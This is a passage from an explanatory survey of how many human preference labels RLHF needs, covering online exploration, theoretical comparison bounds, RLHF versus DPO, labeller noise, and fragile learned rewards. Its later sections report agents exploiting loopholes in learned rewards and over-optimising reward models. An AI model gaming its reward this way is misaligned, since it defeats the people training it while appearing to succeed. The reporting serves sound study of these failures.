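The method needs fewer labels because it generates more text for each one. For each batch of 64 labels, the policy generates sixteen answers to each of 128 prompts, half of which need no labels. That is 32 answers per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline training on 200,000 labels needs about 800,000 answers if the policy goes through the prompts once, so the method uses a tenth as many labels but only about a fifth fewer answers.

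A simulator, rather than people, made all 20,000 of these choices. It used a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, the simulator converted the difference in reward into a Bradley-Terry probability and used that probability to sample a choice. The win rates also came from this simulator.

The experiment's design is reasonable in some respects. All four methods learned from the same simulator, so the experiment does compare how quickly they learn a fixed, complicated set of preferences. The simulator is much larger than the models being trained, so it is hard to copy exactly, and its random draws produce some inconsistent answers.

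The experiment is still easier than learning from people. The simulated choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes, and the simulation leaves out fatigue, changing standards and disagreement between labellers. If a policy learns a style of answer that the simulator overrates, its win rate goes up, though people might like the answers less. Human judges could have compared the final answers from the offline and online models, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did for summaries, but the paper reports no such test.

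Collecting the 20,000 labels from people in batches of 64 would take about 312 rounds, and each round would have to wait for the previous one. If a round took an hour, the work would last 13 days without a break.

Testing a pair-selection method on recorded human choices would cost less than collecting new labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes such a method and tests it on existing preference datasets and synthetic data. Recorded choices can show whether a selection rule helps with real human labels, but they can't test online collection because they don't include labels for the new answers the policy generates as it improves.

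Independent replication is difficult. Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results, and their prompts come from an internal collection. They developed all four methods by trial and error. An outsider therefore cannot check whether they tuned the offline baseline as much as the new method.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also expect their method to match, with one million labels, what offline training would achieve with one billion. This gain of 1,000 times is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate,

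$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants chosen to fit the results. They then extended the curves. Their training set had 200,000 prompts, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone tried.

Under this formula, the gain grows as a power of $n$, and the power depends on the ratio of the two methods' $b$ values. To go from a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million, the ratio has to be about 2.2. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at one million labels, and a ratio of 2.5 would give about 3,500. A small error in fitting the curves therefore changes the projection greatly.

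The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100% as labels accumulate. If the new method levelled off at, say, 90%, extra labels would stop helping it and the gain would shrink as offline training caught up. The experiments support a tenfold saving under simulated conditions, but the larger figure is a guess about amounts of data that nobody has tested.

### Exploration without a reward model

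Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, with no reward model. Their best version improved somewhat on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online method.

A likely reason is that a reward model can score unlabelled answers, just as it scored robot behaviour that nobody had watched. In each batch, the labeller compares 128 answers out of 2,048. The reward model scores the rest too, and the policy can learn from the best and worst of them. Without a reward model, the policy learns only from the labelled pairs. However, the paper gives few details of the direct versions, so somebody else might get them to work better.

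Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to improve such direct methods. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus to the DPO objective for answers unlike those that earlier comparisons covered. A frozen language model describes each pair of answers with a vector ψ of 512 numbers. The bonus is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

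where the sum runs over all past comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that lets the calculation start. If λ is 1 and every past pair has the same vector of length 1, the square root is 1 before the first comparison, 0.5 after three and 0.1 after 99. A pair that differs in some new way still gets the full bonus.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and compared DEPO with ordinary online DPO and two earlier exploration methods, XPO and POPO. An existing reward model supplied the labels and determined the win rates in the first two columns, but AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge. For the coding problems, the researchers trained a different model, using test cases to decide which of two programs was better. The last column gives the percentage of coding problems solved.

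| Method | Prompts like those in training | General prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Easy coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 | 57.6 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 | 58.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 58.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 | 62.5 |

DEPO leads in every column, though its lead over POPO is small except in coding. It tied with XPO on a set of school maths problems and barely improved over the starting model on a test of difficult science questions.

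The paper doesn't report how many labels DEPO saved, but its results allow a rough estimate. DEPO had win rates of 68.9% and 89.5% in the first two columns after two rounds, and DPO had higher ones after three. If each round used the same number of labels, DEPO saved less than a third of the labels by these measures. The DPO baseline was already collecting new answers each round, which may partly explain why the saving looks so much smaller than tenfold.

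### Comparisons that miss the uncertainty

Li and Yan found a flaw in several exploration methods of this kind. The methods favour answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a reference answer, but labelling the pairs they select may not reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose there are three possible answers about the wine stain. One is good and has a reward of 1, and the other two are useless and have a reward of 0. The good answer is also the reference. A method called VPO has little information about how the useless answers compare with the reference, so it treats them as promising and makes the policy write them more often. It then draws both answers for the next comparison from this policy. The labeller compares the two useless answers with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how they compare with the good one.

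Li and Yan prove that VPO can stay stuck in this way, with probability at least 16%, for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible reward to β. When the ratio is 10, that number is about 11,000.

Comparing each new answer with one from the starting model, as XPO does, fixes this example but fails in others. If the starting model usually writes poor answers, the new one nearly always wins, and the labels barely distinguish good new answers from excellent ones. Li and Yan propose taking one answer from the current model and one from the version just before it, so that the comparison answer improves along with the model. Their guarantees cover a simplified problem with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

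An ablation of DEPO partly supports this argument. After three rounds, the win rate on general prompts was 92.5% when both answers came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting model. The average reward was also much lower in the second case. The experiment did not test Li and Yan's own scheme of pairing successive policies. Asghari and colleagues' rule also draws both answers from the current policy, but it selects the pair whose own outcome is most uncertain under the reward model, so each label bears directly on that uncertainty. The rule can still miss a good answer that the policy almost never writes, because such an answer will rarely be among the sixteen candidates.

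## How many comparisons are needed in theory

One comparison carries less information than one reward, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent gets a reward at every step. Yet in the 2017 experiments, simulated robots trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward.

A likely explanation is that the agent needs a lot of experience to learn what its actions do, but needs labels only to learn what people want, which may be much simpler. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves a version of this argument.

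### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

Their method, the preference-to-reward interface, sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the people who answer. The algorithm acts in the environment and requests a reward for each run, as usual. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that are still plausible and one reference run, recorded at the start while the agent moves at random. When the algorithm requests a reward, the interface does the following.

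1. If it has scored this run before, it returns the stored score.
2. Otherwise, it calculates how much better the run is than the reference run under each plausible reward function. If the results agree to within a tolerance $g$, it returns one of them and asks nobody.
3. If the results disagree, people compare the run with the reference run many times. The interface converts the share who prefer the new run into a reward difference, returns that number, and removes the reward functions that no longer fit the answers.

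The conversion uses the choice curve, which maps each difference in reward to the probability of a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this curve is logistic.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the table-cleaning robot wipes up a stain. Under the plausible reward functions, this run scores between 2.0 and 2.1 points above the reference run, so the interface returns 2.0 without requesting a comparison. Then the robot stacks some plates, and the plausible scores range from 0.5 to 3 points above the reference, so the interface requests comparisons. If 73% of the answers favour stacking, the logistic curve gives a difference of 1.0, and the interface discards the functions that give a difference near 3.

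The 2017 method also measured disagreement between reward models, but used it only to choose which pairs to show, whereas the interface uses it to determine whether to request a comparison at all.

Wang and colleagues compare this with two simpler plans. In the first, people judge every run, so their work grows with the length of training and the agent has to wait for them each time. In the second, people teach the whole reward function before training, which requires clips of everything the agent might later do. Collecting those clips is an exploration problem at least as hard as the reinforcement learning itself.

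### The theorem

Suppose an algorithm needs $C$ environment samples to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Suppose also that it still succeeds when every reward it receives is wrong by up to $g$. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the same algorithm finds such a policy through the interface using

$$C\ \text{environment samples}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons}$$

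The symbol $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

The number $d$, called the eluder dimension, measures how complicated the reward could be. It is the length of the longest list of runs in which the earlier runs never determine the next run's reward, because two possible reward functions roughly agree on all the earlier runs but disagree on the next one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is roughly the number of features. If each action in each state has its own unrelated reward, $d$ is roughly the number of state-action pairs.

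The number α is the smallest slope of the choice curve over all possible reward differences. The tolerance $g$ depends on the algorithm. For an environment with a small, finite number of states, it is about ε divided by the number of steps in an episode.

The formula contains $d$ twice. One factor of $d$ is roughly the number of runs people have to judge, since the plausible reward functions can disagree about only that many. The other comes from the comparisons needed for each run. Errors in the judgements add up across runs, so each run needs roughly $d/(\alpha^2g^2)$ comparisons to keep the total error small.

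### The slope of the choice curve

The slope matters because the interface inverts the curve to infer the difference between two runs from the measured share of preferences. Suppose that share is one percentage point too low. If the two runs are equally good, the share is 49% instead of 50%, and the inferred difference is −0.04 instead of 0. If one run is better by 5 points, the share is 98.3% instead of 99.3%, and the inferred difference is 4.1 instead of 5.

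For the logistic curve, the slope is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring the better run.

| Largest reward difference | How often the better run wins | Slope α | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 485 million |

If each step is worth between 0 and 1, two single steps differ by at most 1, but two ten-step runs can differ by 10. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the length of the runs people compare. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conjecture that the slope near the differences that actually occur would be enough.

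The bound is probably too pessimistic for flat curves, because answers to one-sided pairs also vary less. For the logistic curve, measuring a difference of 5 to a given accuracy takes about 38 times as many answers as measuring a difference near 0, while the factor of 1/α² gives about 1,400 times.

The choice of reference run makes the problem worse. Once the agent is good, its runs nearly always beat a random one, so the comparisons fall on the flat part of the curve. Li and Yan made the same objection to comparing a language model's new answers with those of its starting model.

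### Simple rewards and complicated ones

In the next table, a robot has four possible actions in each state and ten steps per episode. People compare single steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The robot's return must be within 1 point of the best possible return, on a scale of 0 to 10. The figures come from Wang and colleagues' formulas without the constant and logarithmic factors, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

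| States | Reward | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Five features | 400,000 | 65,000 |
| 10,000 | Five features | 40 million | 65,000 |
| 100 | Separate value for every action in every state | 400,000 | 416 million |

In the first two rows, the larger environment takes a hundred times as much experience to learn, but people don't need to make more comparisons because the goal is no more complicated. In the last row, the reward has no pattern, so an answer about one action gives no information about the others, and the bound is about a thousand comparisons per episode.

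Even 65,000 comparisons is far more than the 700 that sufficed for much harder robot tasks. The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee and doesn't predict how many comparisons a particular task will need. Counting features can also exaggerate how complicated a reward is. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, which is about 17 million when squared, but people's preferences may depend on only a few of those features.

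Treating the reinforcement learning algorithm as a black box accounts for some of the comparisons needed. When people compare whole runs, the interface's bound on comparisons for one algorithm grows with the cube of $d$. Wang and colleagues rebuilt that algorithm to learn directly from comparisons, which made the bound linear in $d$, but the number of comparisons then also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

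### Goals that no number of answers can settle

The theorem assumes that the choice curve is known and never completely flat. Wang and colleagues show with two small examples that the best policy can be impossible to determine if either assumption fails.

The first failure occurs when people never make a mistake, as in Knox and colleagues' example of a gamble. Suppose people always prefer stacked plates to a plain wipe, and a plain wipe to a broken plate. The robot can wipe around the plates, or try to stack them with an equal chance of success and breakage. These two reward functions fit every answer:

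| | Stacked plates | Plain wipe | Broken plate | Average for trying to stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Reward function 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

Under reward function 1 the robot should leave the plates alone, and under reward function 2 it should try to stack them.

Perfect answers are less of a problem when the robot can choose its outcome with certainty, because it then needs to know only the order of the outcomes. Clips that contain several events can also help. For example, one clip might show a successful stack and a broken plate, and another a plain wipe. If people judge by summed reward, they will prefer the wipe under reward function 1 and the clip with the stack and the broken plate under reward function 2.

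In the other example, people do make mistakes, but nobody knows the shape of the choice curve. They prefer the best outcome to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these shares if the reward gaps between neighbouring outcomes are 0.85 and 1.39. A curve that rises in a straight line and then bends fits them equally well if the gaps are 0.2 and 0.3.

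Now let the robot choose between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. The gamble is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the logistic curve and slightly better under the other. (Wang and colleagues print the two chances the other way round, which would make the middle outcome better under both curves, but the argument works with the chances given here.)

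Choosing the wrong curve would make little difference in this case, because the gamble breaks even at a 62% chance of success under one curve and 60% under the other. But the logistic curve is still one of the method's assumptions about people's goals, and more labels cannot correct it if it is wrong.

### What a separate reward model saves

Direct preference methods such as DPO, which skip the reward model, might seem to need fewer comparisons, because a reward model learns from the same comparisons and can at best preserve the information in them.

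Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine when learning a separate reward model helps. With unlimited labels and models flexible enough to represent the true reward and the optimal policy, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy. They are also equally label-efficient in the simplest linear case, where the reward of a whole answer is a weighted sum of features and the policy uses the same features, because both methods estimate the same weights from the same data.

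The difference appears when a model generates an answer one token at a time. The reward model only has to score the answer, but the policy has to choose each token based on how well the answer is likely to continue.

Suppose an answer has two words, and its reward is 2 if the second word is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first word has no effect on the reward. After the first word "Blot", the starting model gets the second word right 90% of the time, and after "Bleach" only 10% of the time. With β, the strength of the KL penalty, equal to 1, the best policy gives each first word a value of

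$$\ln\left(0.9e^2+0.1\right)=1.91\quad\text{or}\quad \ln\left(0.1e^2+0.9\right)=0.49$$

It therefore multiplies the odds of "Blot" over "Bleach" by about four. DPO has to learn to prefer "Blot" as the first word, while a reward model can learn that the first word doesn't matter.

Shi and colleagues prove a gap for a two-token task of this kind. Each token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of those for the first token affect the reward, and the weights for the second token are already known. With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the predicted reward differences is at most of order

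$$\frac{k\log d}{n}$$

for a reward model that looks for a solution with only $k$ active features. For DPO it is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. If 5 of 100 features matter, $k\log d$ is 23 and $d$ is 100, so the reward model needs about a quarter as many labels for the same error, leaving out constant factors.

The assumption that few features matter has some support. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can use only 4.2% to 7.5% of a pre-trained model's features.

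The method used in the proof can be slow in practice, because finding the best five features out of a hundred may mean checking 75 million combinations, and the number grows rapidly with more features. A faster method has a proven error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 10,000 comparisons that is 0.048, worse than the 0.01 for DPO. The faster method may do better than its bound, but the theorem does not establish that it beats DPO.

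The bounds for the resulting policy also prove a gap between RLHF and DPO only over a limited range of label counts $n$. The upper bound on RLHF's shortfall falls as $1/\sqrt n$, while the lower bound on DPO's shortfall falls faster, as $1/n$, so with enough labels the DPO bound drops below the RLHF bound.

Shi and colleagues found some experimental evidence that the effect is real. They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of how good or how safe answers were. As the number of comparisons fell, a separate reward model outperformed the reward that DPO's policy implies. The experiment measured how well each method learns the reward, but not how good the final answers are.

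### When the models are too limited

The advantage can reverse if one of the models cannot represent what it has to learn. The table gives Shi and colleagues' results for unlimited labels.

| | Reward model flexible enough | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy flexible enough** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy too limited** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

Reward models can be limited in practice. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy. If the smaller model cannot recognise an excellent answer, reinforcement learning will train the policy towards other answers, while DPO can still learn from the comparisons directly.

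When only the policy model is limited, RLHF has the advantage because it can learn the correct reward and then look for the best policy the model can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implied reward best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the policy with the highest return. Collecting new comparisons during DPO training doesn't always close this gap. If the reward and policy models are limited in the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO do equally well, and DPO with new comparisons can beat both.

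Shi and colleagues tested these cases by freezing parts of the GPT-2 models, and the results matched the predictions. In the test with a good reward model, though, they gave RLHF the model that defined the true reward. RLHF didn't have to learn the reward from labels, so the test doesn't measure label efficiency.

Larger experiments by other groups have had mixed results. Shi and colleagues cite two studies in which RLHF beat DPO when the reward was good, and the original DPO experiments, in which DPO beat RLHF when RLHF used a weak reward model.

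Swamy and colleagues attribute RLHF's advantage to a gap between generation and verification, meaning that checking an answer can be simpler than writing one. In their experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, collecting comparisons online did little to improve DPO. Where checking is no easier than writing, their argument gives no reason to expect a reward model to reduce the number of comparisons needed.

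### Learning from clips without a reward model

DPO was designed for a single answer to a prompt, and it is difficult to extend to robots when chance affects what happens after each action. SP3O, the clip-based method of Assmus and colleagues, removes this restriction.

The agent first records several runs, and the software cuts them into clips, which it pairs at random. SP3O takes several judgements of the same pair and converts the share that favour one clip into a reward difference by inverting the logistic function. If clip A beats clip B by a wide margin, training makes the actions in A much more likely and those in B much less likely. After each update, SP3O corrects for the change in how likely the policy is to take those actions, so it can reuse the same comparisons several times.

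Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with Online DPO and two other methods without a reward model, P3O and ZPG, on three simulated robots. They trained every method 100 times in each setting. As episodes became longer, SP3O's average reward per step stayed level or rose on all three robots, while each of the other methods got worse on at least one. At the longest episode length, SP3O with at least one choice of clip length beat all three alternatives on every robot.

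They also trained a six-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, comparing single sentences instead of whole passages. On short passages, SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. On longer passages, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods slowed down.

These results support comparing clips instead of long runs. They don't support dropping the reward model, because none of the alternatives used a reward model and all the methods needed a huge number of labels. In the robot tests, the scripted teacher gave 50 answers for each pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step clips, SP3O would use 900 pairs in each of 100 updates, for a total of 4.5 million answers, while the agent would take only a million steps.

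The alternatives that compared 45 pairs of whole runs per update would receive 225,000 answers. Assmus and colleagues matched the number of steps the teacher saw, which is fair if viewing time is what matters, but SP3O received twenty times as many answers as these alternatives. The teacher also knew how much reward the agent collected after each clip ended, which a person would have to guess.

Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs extensive feedback throughout training and say it suits cases where feedback is easy to obtain. Google DeepMind ran a more direct test with language models, in which updates without a reward model performed much worse than the online method that used one.

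### Rankings and near-ties

Wang and colleagues prove that asking people to rank $K$ runs at a time reduces their bound on the number of questions by a factor of up to about $K$, if people follow the Plackett-Luce model. To compare two runs five times, for example, they put five copies of each into a list of ten and treat the ranking as five independent comparisons. A real person would notice that the copies were identical, and Wang and colleagues concede that the saving may be an artefact of the model.

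For choosing which pairs to label, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives a guarantee that depends on how difficult the particular pairs are. The goal is to predict the better answer in every pair of a fixed collection. A wide margin of error is harmless if it doesn't include zero, because the better answer is already clear. The simpler of the paper's two methods therefore scores each pair by

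$$\text{margin of error}-|\text{estimated reward difference}|$$

and asks about the pair with the highest score. A difference of 3 with a margin of 2 scores −1 and needs no more labels. A difference of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it may be worth asking about.

The new rule can require far fewer labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. A rule that reduces all the margins equally needs a number of labels proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. The new rule needs a number proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200.

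But half of those 200 labels go to a pair in which people would choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time. Getting that pair wrong would hardly affect a policy. The guarantee covers the order of every pair, and the paper does not establish how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it. The more elaborate method, which has the general guarantee, also requires a second round of answers to all its main questions, because the proof needs a final set of answers that did not influence the choice of questions.

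### Smooth rewards without a list of features

A reward may follow a smooth pattern that no short list of features can describe. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies this case with kernels, functions that measure how similar two steps are. Its algorithm runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one answer about which run was better. It must infer the reward of every step from these answers.

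They prove that the average shortfall of the policies approaches zero as the number of comparisons $K$ grows. The total shortfall is at most of order

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $b$ is higher for smoother functions and lower when each step has more dimensions. This guarantees that one bit per comparison is enough to learn eventually, but it can be very slow. If $b$ is 2, the exponent is about 0.92, and halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. For extremely smooth functions, it takes only about four times as many.

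The bound also depends on the flattest part of the choice curve, as the preference-to-reward theorem does. Because the algorithm requires a human comparison after every two runs, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of runs.

### People who do not fit the assumptions

These guarantees assume more regularity than real people show. The preference-to-reward theorem requires the true reward to belong to the class of functions the interface starts with. It also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent, but one person asked fifty times would probably give the same answer each time. Asking fifty different people avoids this, but if 73% of them firmly prefer stacked plates, that share measures how many people like stacking, not how much better stacking is.

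The agent's algorithm also has to meet conditions. Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to algorithms with a proven upper limit on how much experience they need, not to the deep-learning methods used to get the results on robots, such as SAC and PPO.

People's preferences can go in a circle, in which case no reward function fits them. Suppose two thirds of people prefer walking to hopping, two thirds prefer hopping to crawling, and two thirds prefer crawling to walking. Whichever gait the robot uses, most people would prefer another. Wang and colleagues propose looking instead for a von Neumann winner, a policy that people prefer to any other at least half the time on average. In this example, the robot would choose each gait a third of the time.

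The agent can learn such a policy by playing against a copy of itself, with a reward of 1 for the run the person prefers. Wang and colleagues show that existing algorithms can learn it efficiently when people judge only the final state. But without a reward function to predict people's preferences, every pair of runs needs a new comparison, so the number of comparisons again grows with the number of episodes.

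## Errors in the labels and in the learned reward

Most of the label counts so far come from scripted teachers that always answer correctly. Human mistakes distort the reward model, and training then pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour the model overrates. Even a reward model fitted to correct answers has errors, because a few hundred comparisons leave most behaviour unlabelled.

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why a preference-trained Atari agent might score badly. The reward model may not fit the labels, or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward. The person giving the labels may also press the wrong key, or want something other than a high game score. Experiments with a perfect scripted teacher exclude these last two problems, so they can't measure how much either one lowers the score.

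### Simulated mistakes

Some of PEBBLE's creators also built *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with imperfect scripted teachers. They started from a perfect teacher and changed one thing at a time.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total true reward |
| Stoc | Draws its answer at random from the Bradley-Terry probability |
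| Mistake | Gives the opposite of the Oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two totals are close |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips earn very little |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

The thresholds for "close" (the Equal teacher) and "very little" (the Skip teacher) are both a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip. If that average is 30 points, the Equal teacher treats totals less than 3 points apart as a tie. The Myopic teacher imitates a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same definitions.

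Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method on a walker, a four-legged robot and two robot arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. The paper shows the size of these drops only in charts, and its discussion omits the results for the Myopic teacher.

On the four-legged robot, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the Oracle, probably because the Oracle has to choose even between two nearly identical clips. Training on that choice pushes the clips' predicted total rewards apart, although the difference between them hardly matters. Training on a tie brings the two totals closer together.

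The Stoc results are harder to interpret because the teacher's error rate depends on the units of the benchmark's reward. If two clips differ by 1 point of reward, the teacher picks the worse one 27% of the time. If every reward were ten times as large, the same clips would differ by 10 points, and the teacher would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 times. Lee and colleagues adapted the Equal and Skip thresholds to each task's rewards but used the same Stoc setting for every task.

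The Mistake teacher's effect on label counts is easier to estimate. When both answers to a question are equally likely, an error-free label provides one bit of information. If one label in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, each label provides at most 0.53 bits. Even an ideal learning algorithm would need about 1.9 times as many of these labels to get the same information.

### How often people are wrong

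Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their human-labelled Atari experiments, so the Mistake teacher is at the upper end of that range. They also tested a scripted teacher at various mistake rates. Rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips are ties, and a mistake in one of the few informative labels does more harm.

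Labellers disagree more often than they would at these error rates. If two labellers each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs. The contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT agreed on about 73%, which would mean each made mistakes about 16% of the time. At that rate, an ideal algorithm would need about 2.7 times as many labels as it would if the labels contained no mistakes.

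That figure is only a rough guide. People sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because anyone is wrong. They also disagree mostly about close pairs, where a wrong answer does little harm, whereas the Mistake teacher is just as likely to err on an obvious pair, such as one in which the robot breaks a plate in only one of the clips. In the 2017 robot experiments, human labels usually ranged from half as effective as scripted labels to equally effective. When a paper reports success with 100 scripted labels, it is therefore reasonable to expect that a person would need to give between 100 and 300, if that person wants the behavior the scripted labels favor.

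Extra labels reduce the effect of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. In Qbert, the reward model trained on human labels did not learn small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a 25-step clip. But over 1,000 steps, its predicted reward matched the game's score well.

Consistent errors do not cancel out as more labels are collected. The Pong labellers who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring would have taught the same wrong goal with ten times as many labels. In such cases, no multiplier can convert the number of scripted labels needed into the number of human labels needed.

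### Losses that tolerate noise

One possible remedy is to treat each label as less certain when training the reward model. Lee and colleagues replaced the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, then trained PEBBLE on the walker with 500 labels from the Mistake teacher, but the gains were marginal.

They describe softening the labels as following the 2017 method, but that method caps the loss from a wrong answer at 3.0, and softening sets no cap. If the reward model scores clip A 10 points above clip B and the softened label wrongly favours B, the loss is 9.5. The experiment therefore shows that softened labels did little against wrong answers, but it does not test the 2017 method. Softened labels did help STAR when there were few labels.

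### Training new agents on old reward models

Even with correct labels, a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the comparisons covered. The agent trained alongside it may never behave in other ways, so the agent's good performance can hide large errors in how the reward model scores other behaviour.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors by freezing finished reward models and training new agents on them from scratch. In one experiment with a simulated cheetah, every reward model learned from 2,000 scripted comparisons, but they varied how long the original agent trained between batches of labels, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model.

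When the original agents trained for longer, they ran better, but the new agents ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the choice of labelled clips caused this. In one of the 8-million-step runs, most of the labelled clips showed good running, while clips from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range from bad to good. A new agent runs badly at first, and a reward model trained on few comparisons of bad and mediocre running guides it poorly.

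Label count and the original agent's score are enough for choosing among these runs only if nobody will need the reward model again. By those two measures, the 8-million-step version is the best choice.

Asking only about recent behaviour, as QPA does, may also have this drawback. Hu and colleagues did not train new agents on QPA's reward models, so the size of the drawback is unknown.

How often new agents fail clearly depends on the task, and McKinney and colleagues give no overall rate. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, new agents did much worse than the original ones in three of nine games. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent only had to reach one corner, training the original agent for longer did not make new agents fail more often.

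### Ensembles and invented rewards

Another grid experiment shows how such a failure can happen. The grid has two rooms with a narrow gap between them, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few comparisons showed the outer room. The labels did not determine the reward in the outer room, and the neural network sometimes predicted a higher reward for a cell there than for any cell in the inner room. A new agent trained on that model would go to the outer room.

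With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models instead, all the new agents did at least as well as the originals. Separately trained networks are unlikely to wrongly assign a high reward to the same cell, so averaging shrinks these errors.

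The original agents performed about the same with one reward model as with an ensemble of five, so anyone who measured only their performance would have concluded that the extra models were a waste of computing.

Ensembles need more computation than a single model because the software has to train five networks and run all of them to score each step. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model because an ensemble had slowed their training without improving the choice of clips. They chose clips at random and did not report testing whether an ensemble would have kept their frozen reward models from failing.

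### Loopholes in Atari

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited loopholes in the learned reward, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute partly to badly timed rewards. The reward models matched the true reward better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so they gave roughly the right total but sometimes at the wrong moments.

For example, a reward model for the table-cleaning robot might give some reward for holding the sponge just above a stain, because this usually comes right before wiping. The total reward is about right if the robot then wipes the stain, but a robot that holds the sponge there for an hour keeps collecting reward without cleaning anything.

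Fresh labels can correct errors in the learned reward that the agent exploits. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they had stopped collecting labels. While they were still collecting them, the true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

The drawback is that somebody has to remain available throughout training. A company can't buy all its labels in one week and then train without supervision. The temporary drops would also matter more for a physical robot, which might break things before the next batch of labels arrives.

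### Measuring over-optimisation

Exploiting these loopholes is an example of over-optimisation, in which training against the reward model raises the score it gives while true performance falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops in language models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* needed far more judgements than people could affordably provide, so it used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model in their place and called that model's scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the study trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. The study then trained policies to maximize the proxies' scores and tracked the policies' gold reward.

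They also tested best-of-n sampling, which needs no policy training. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

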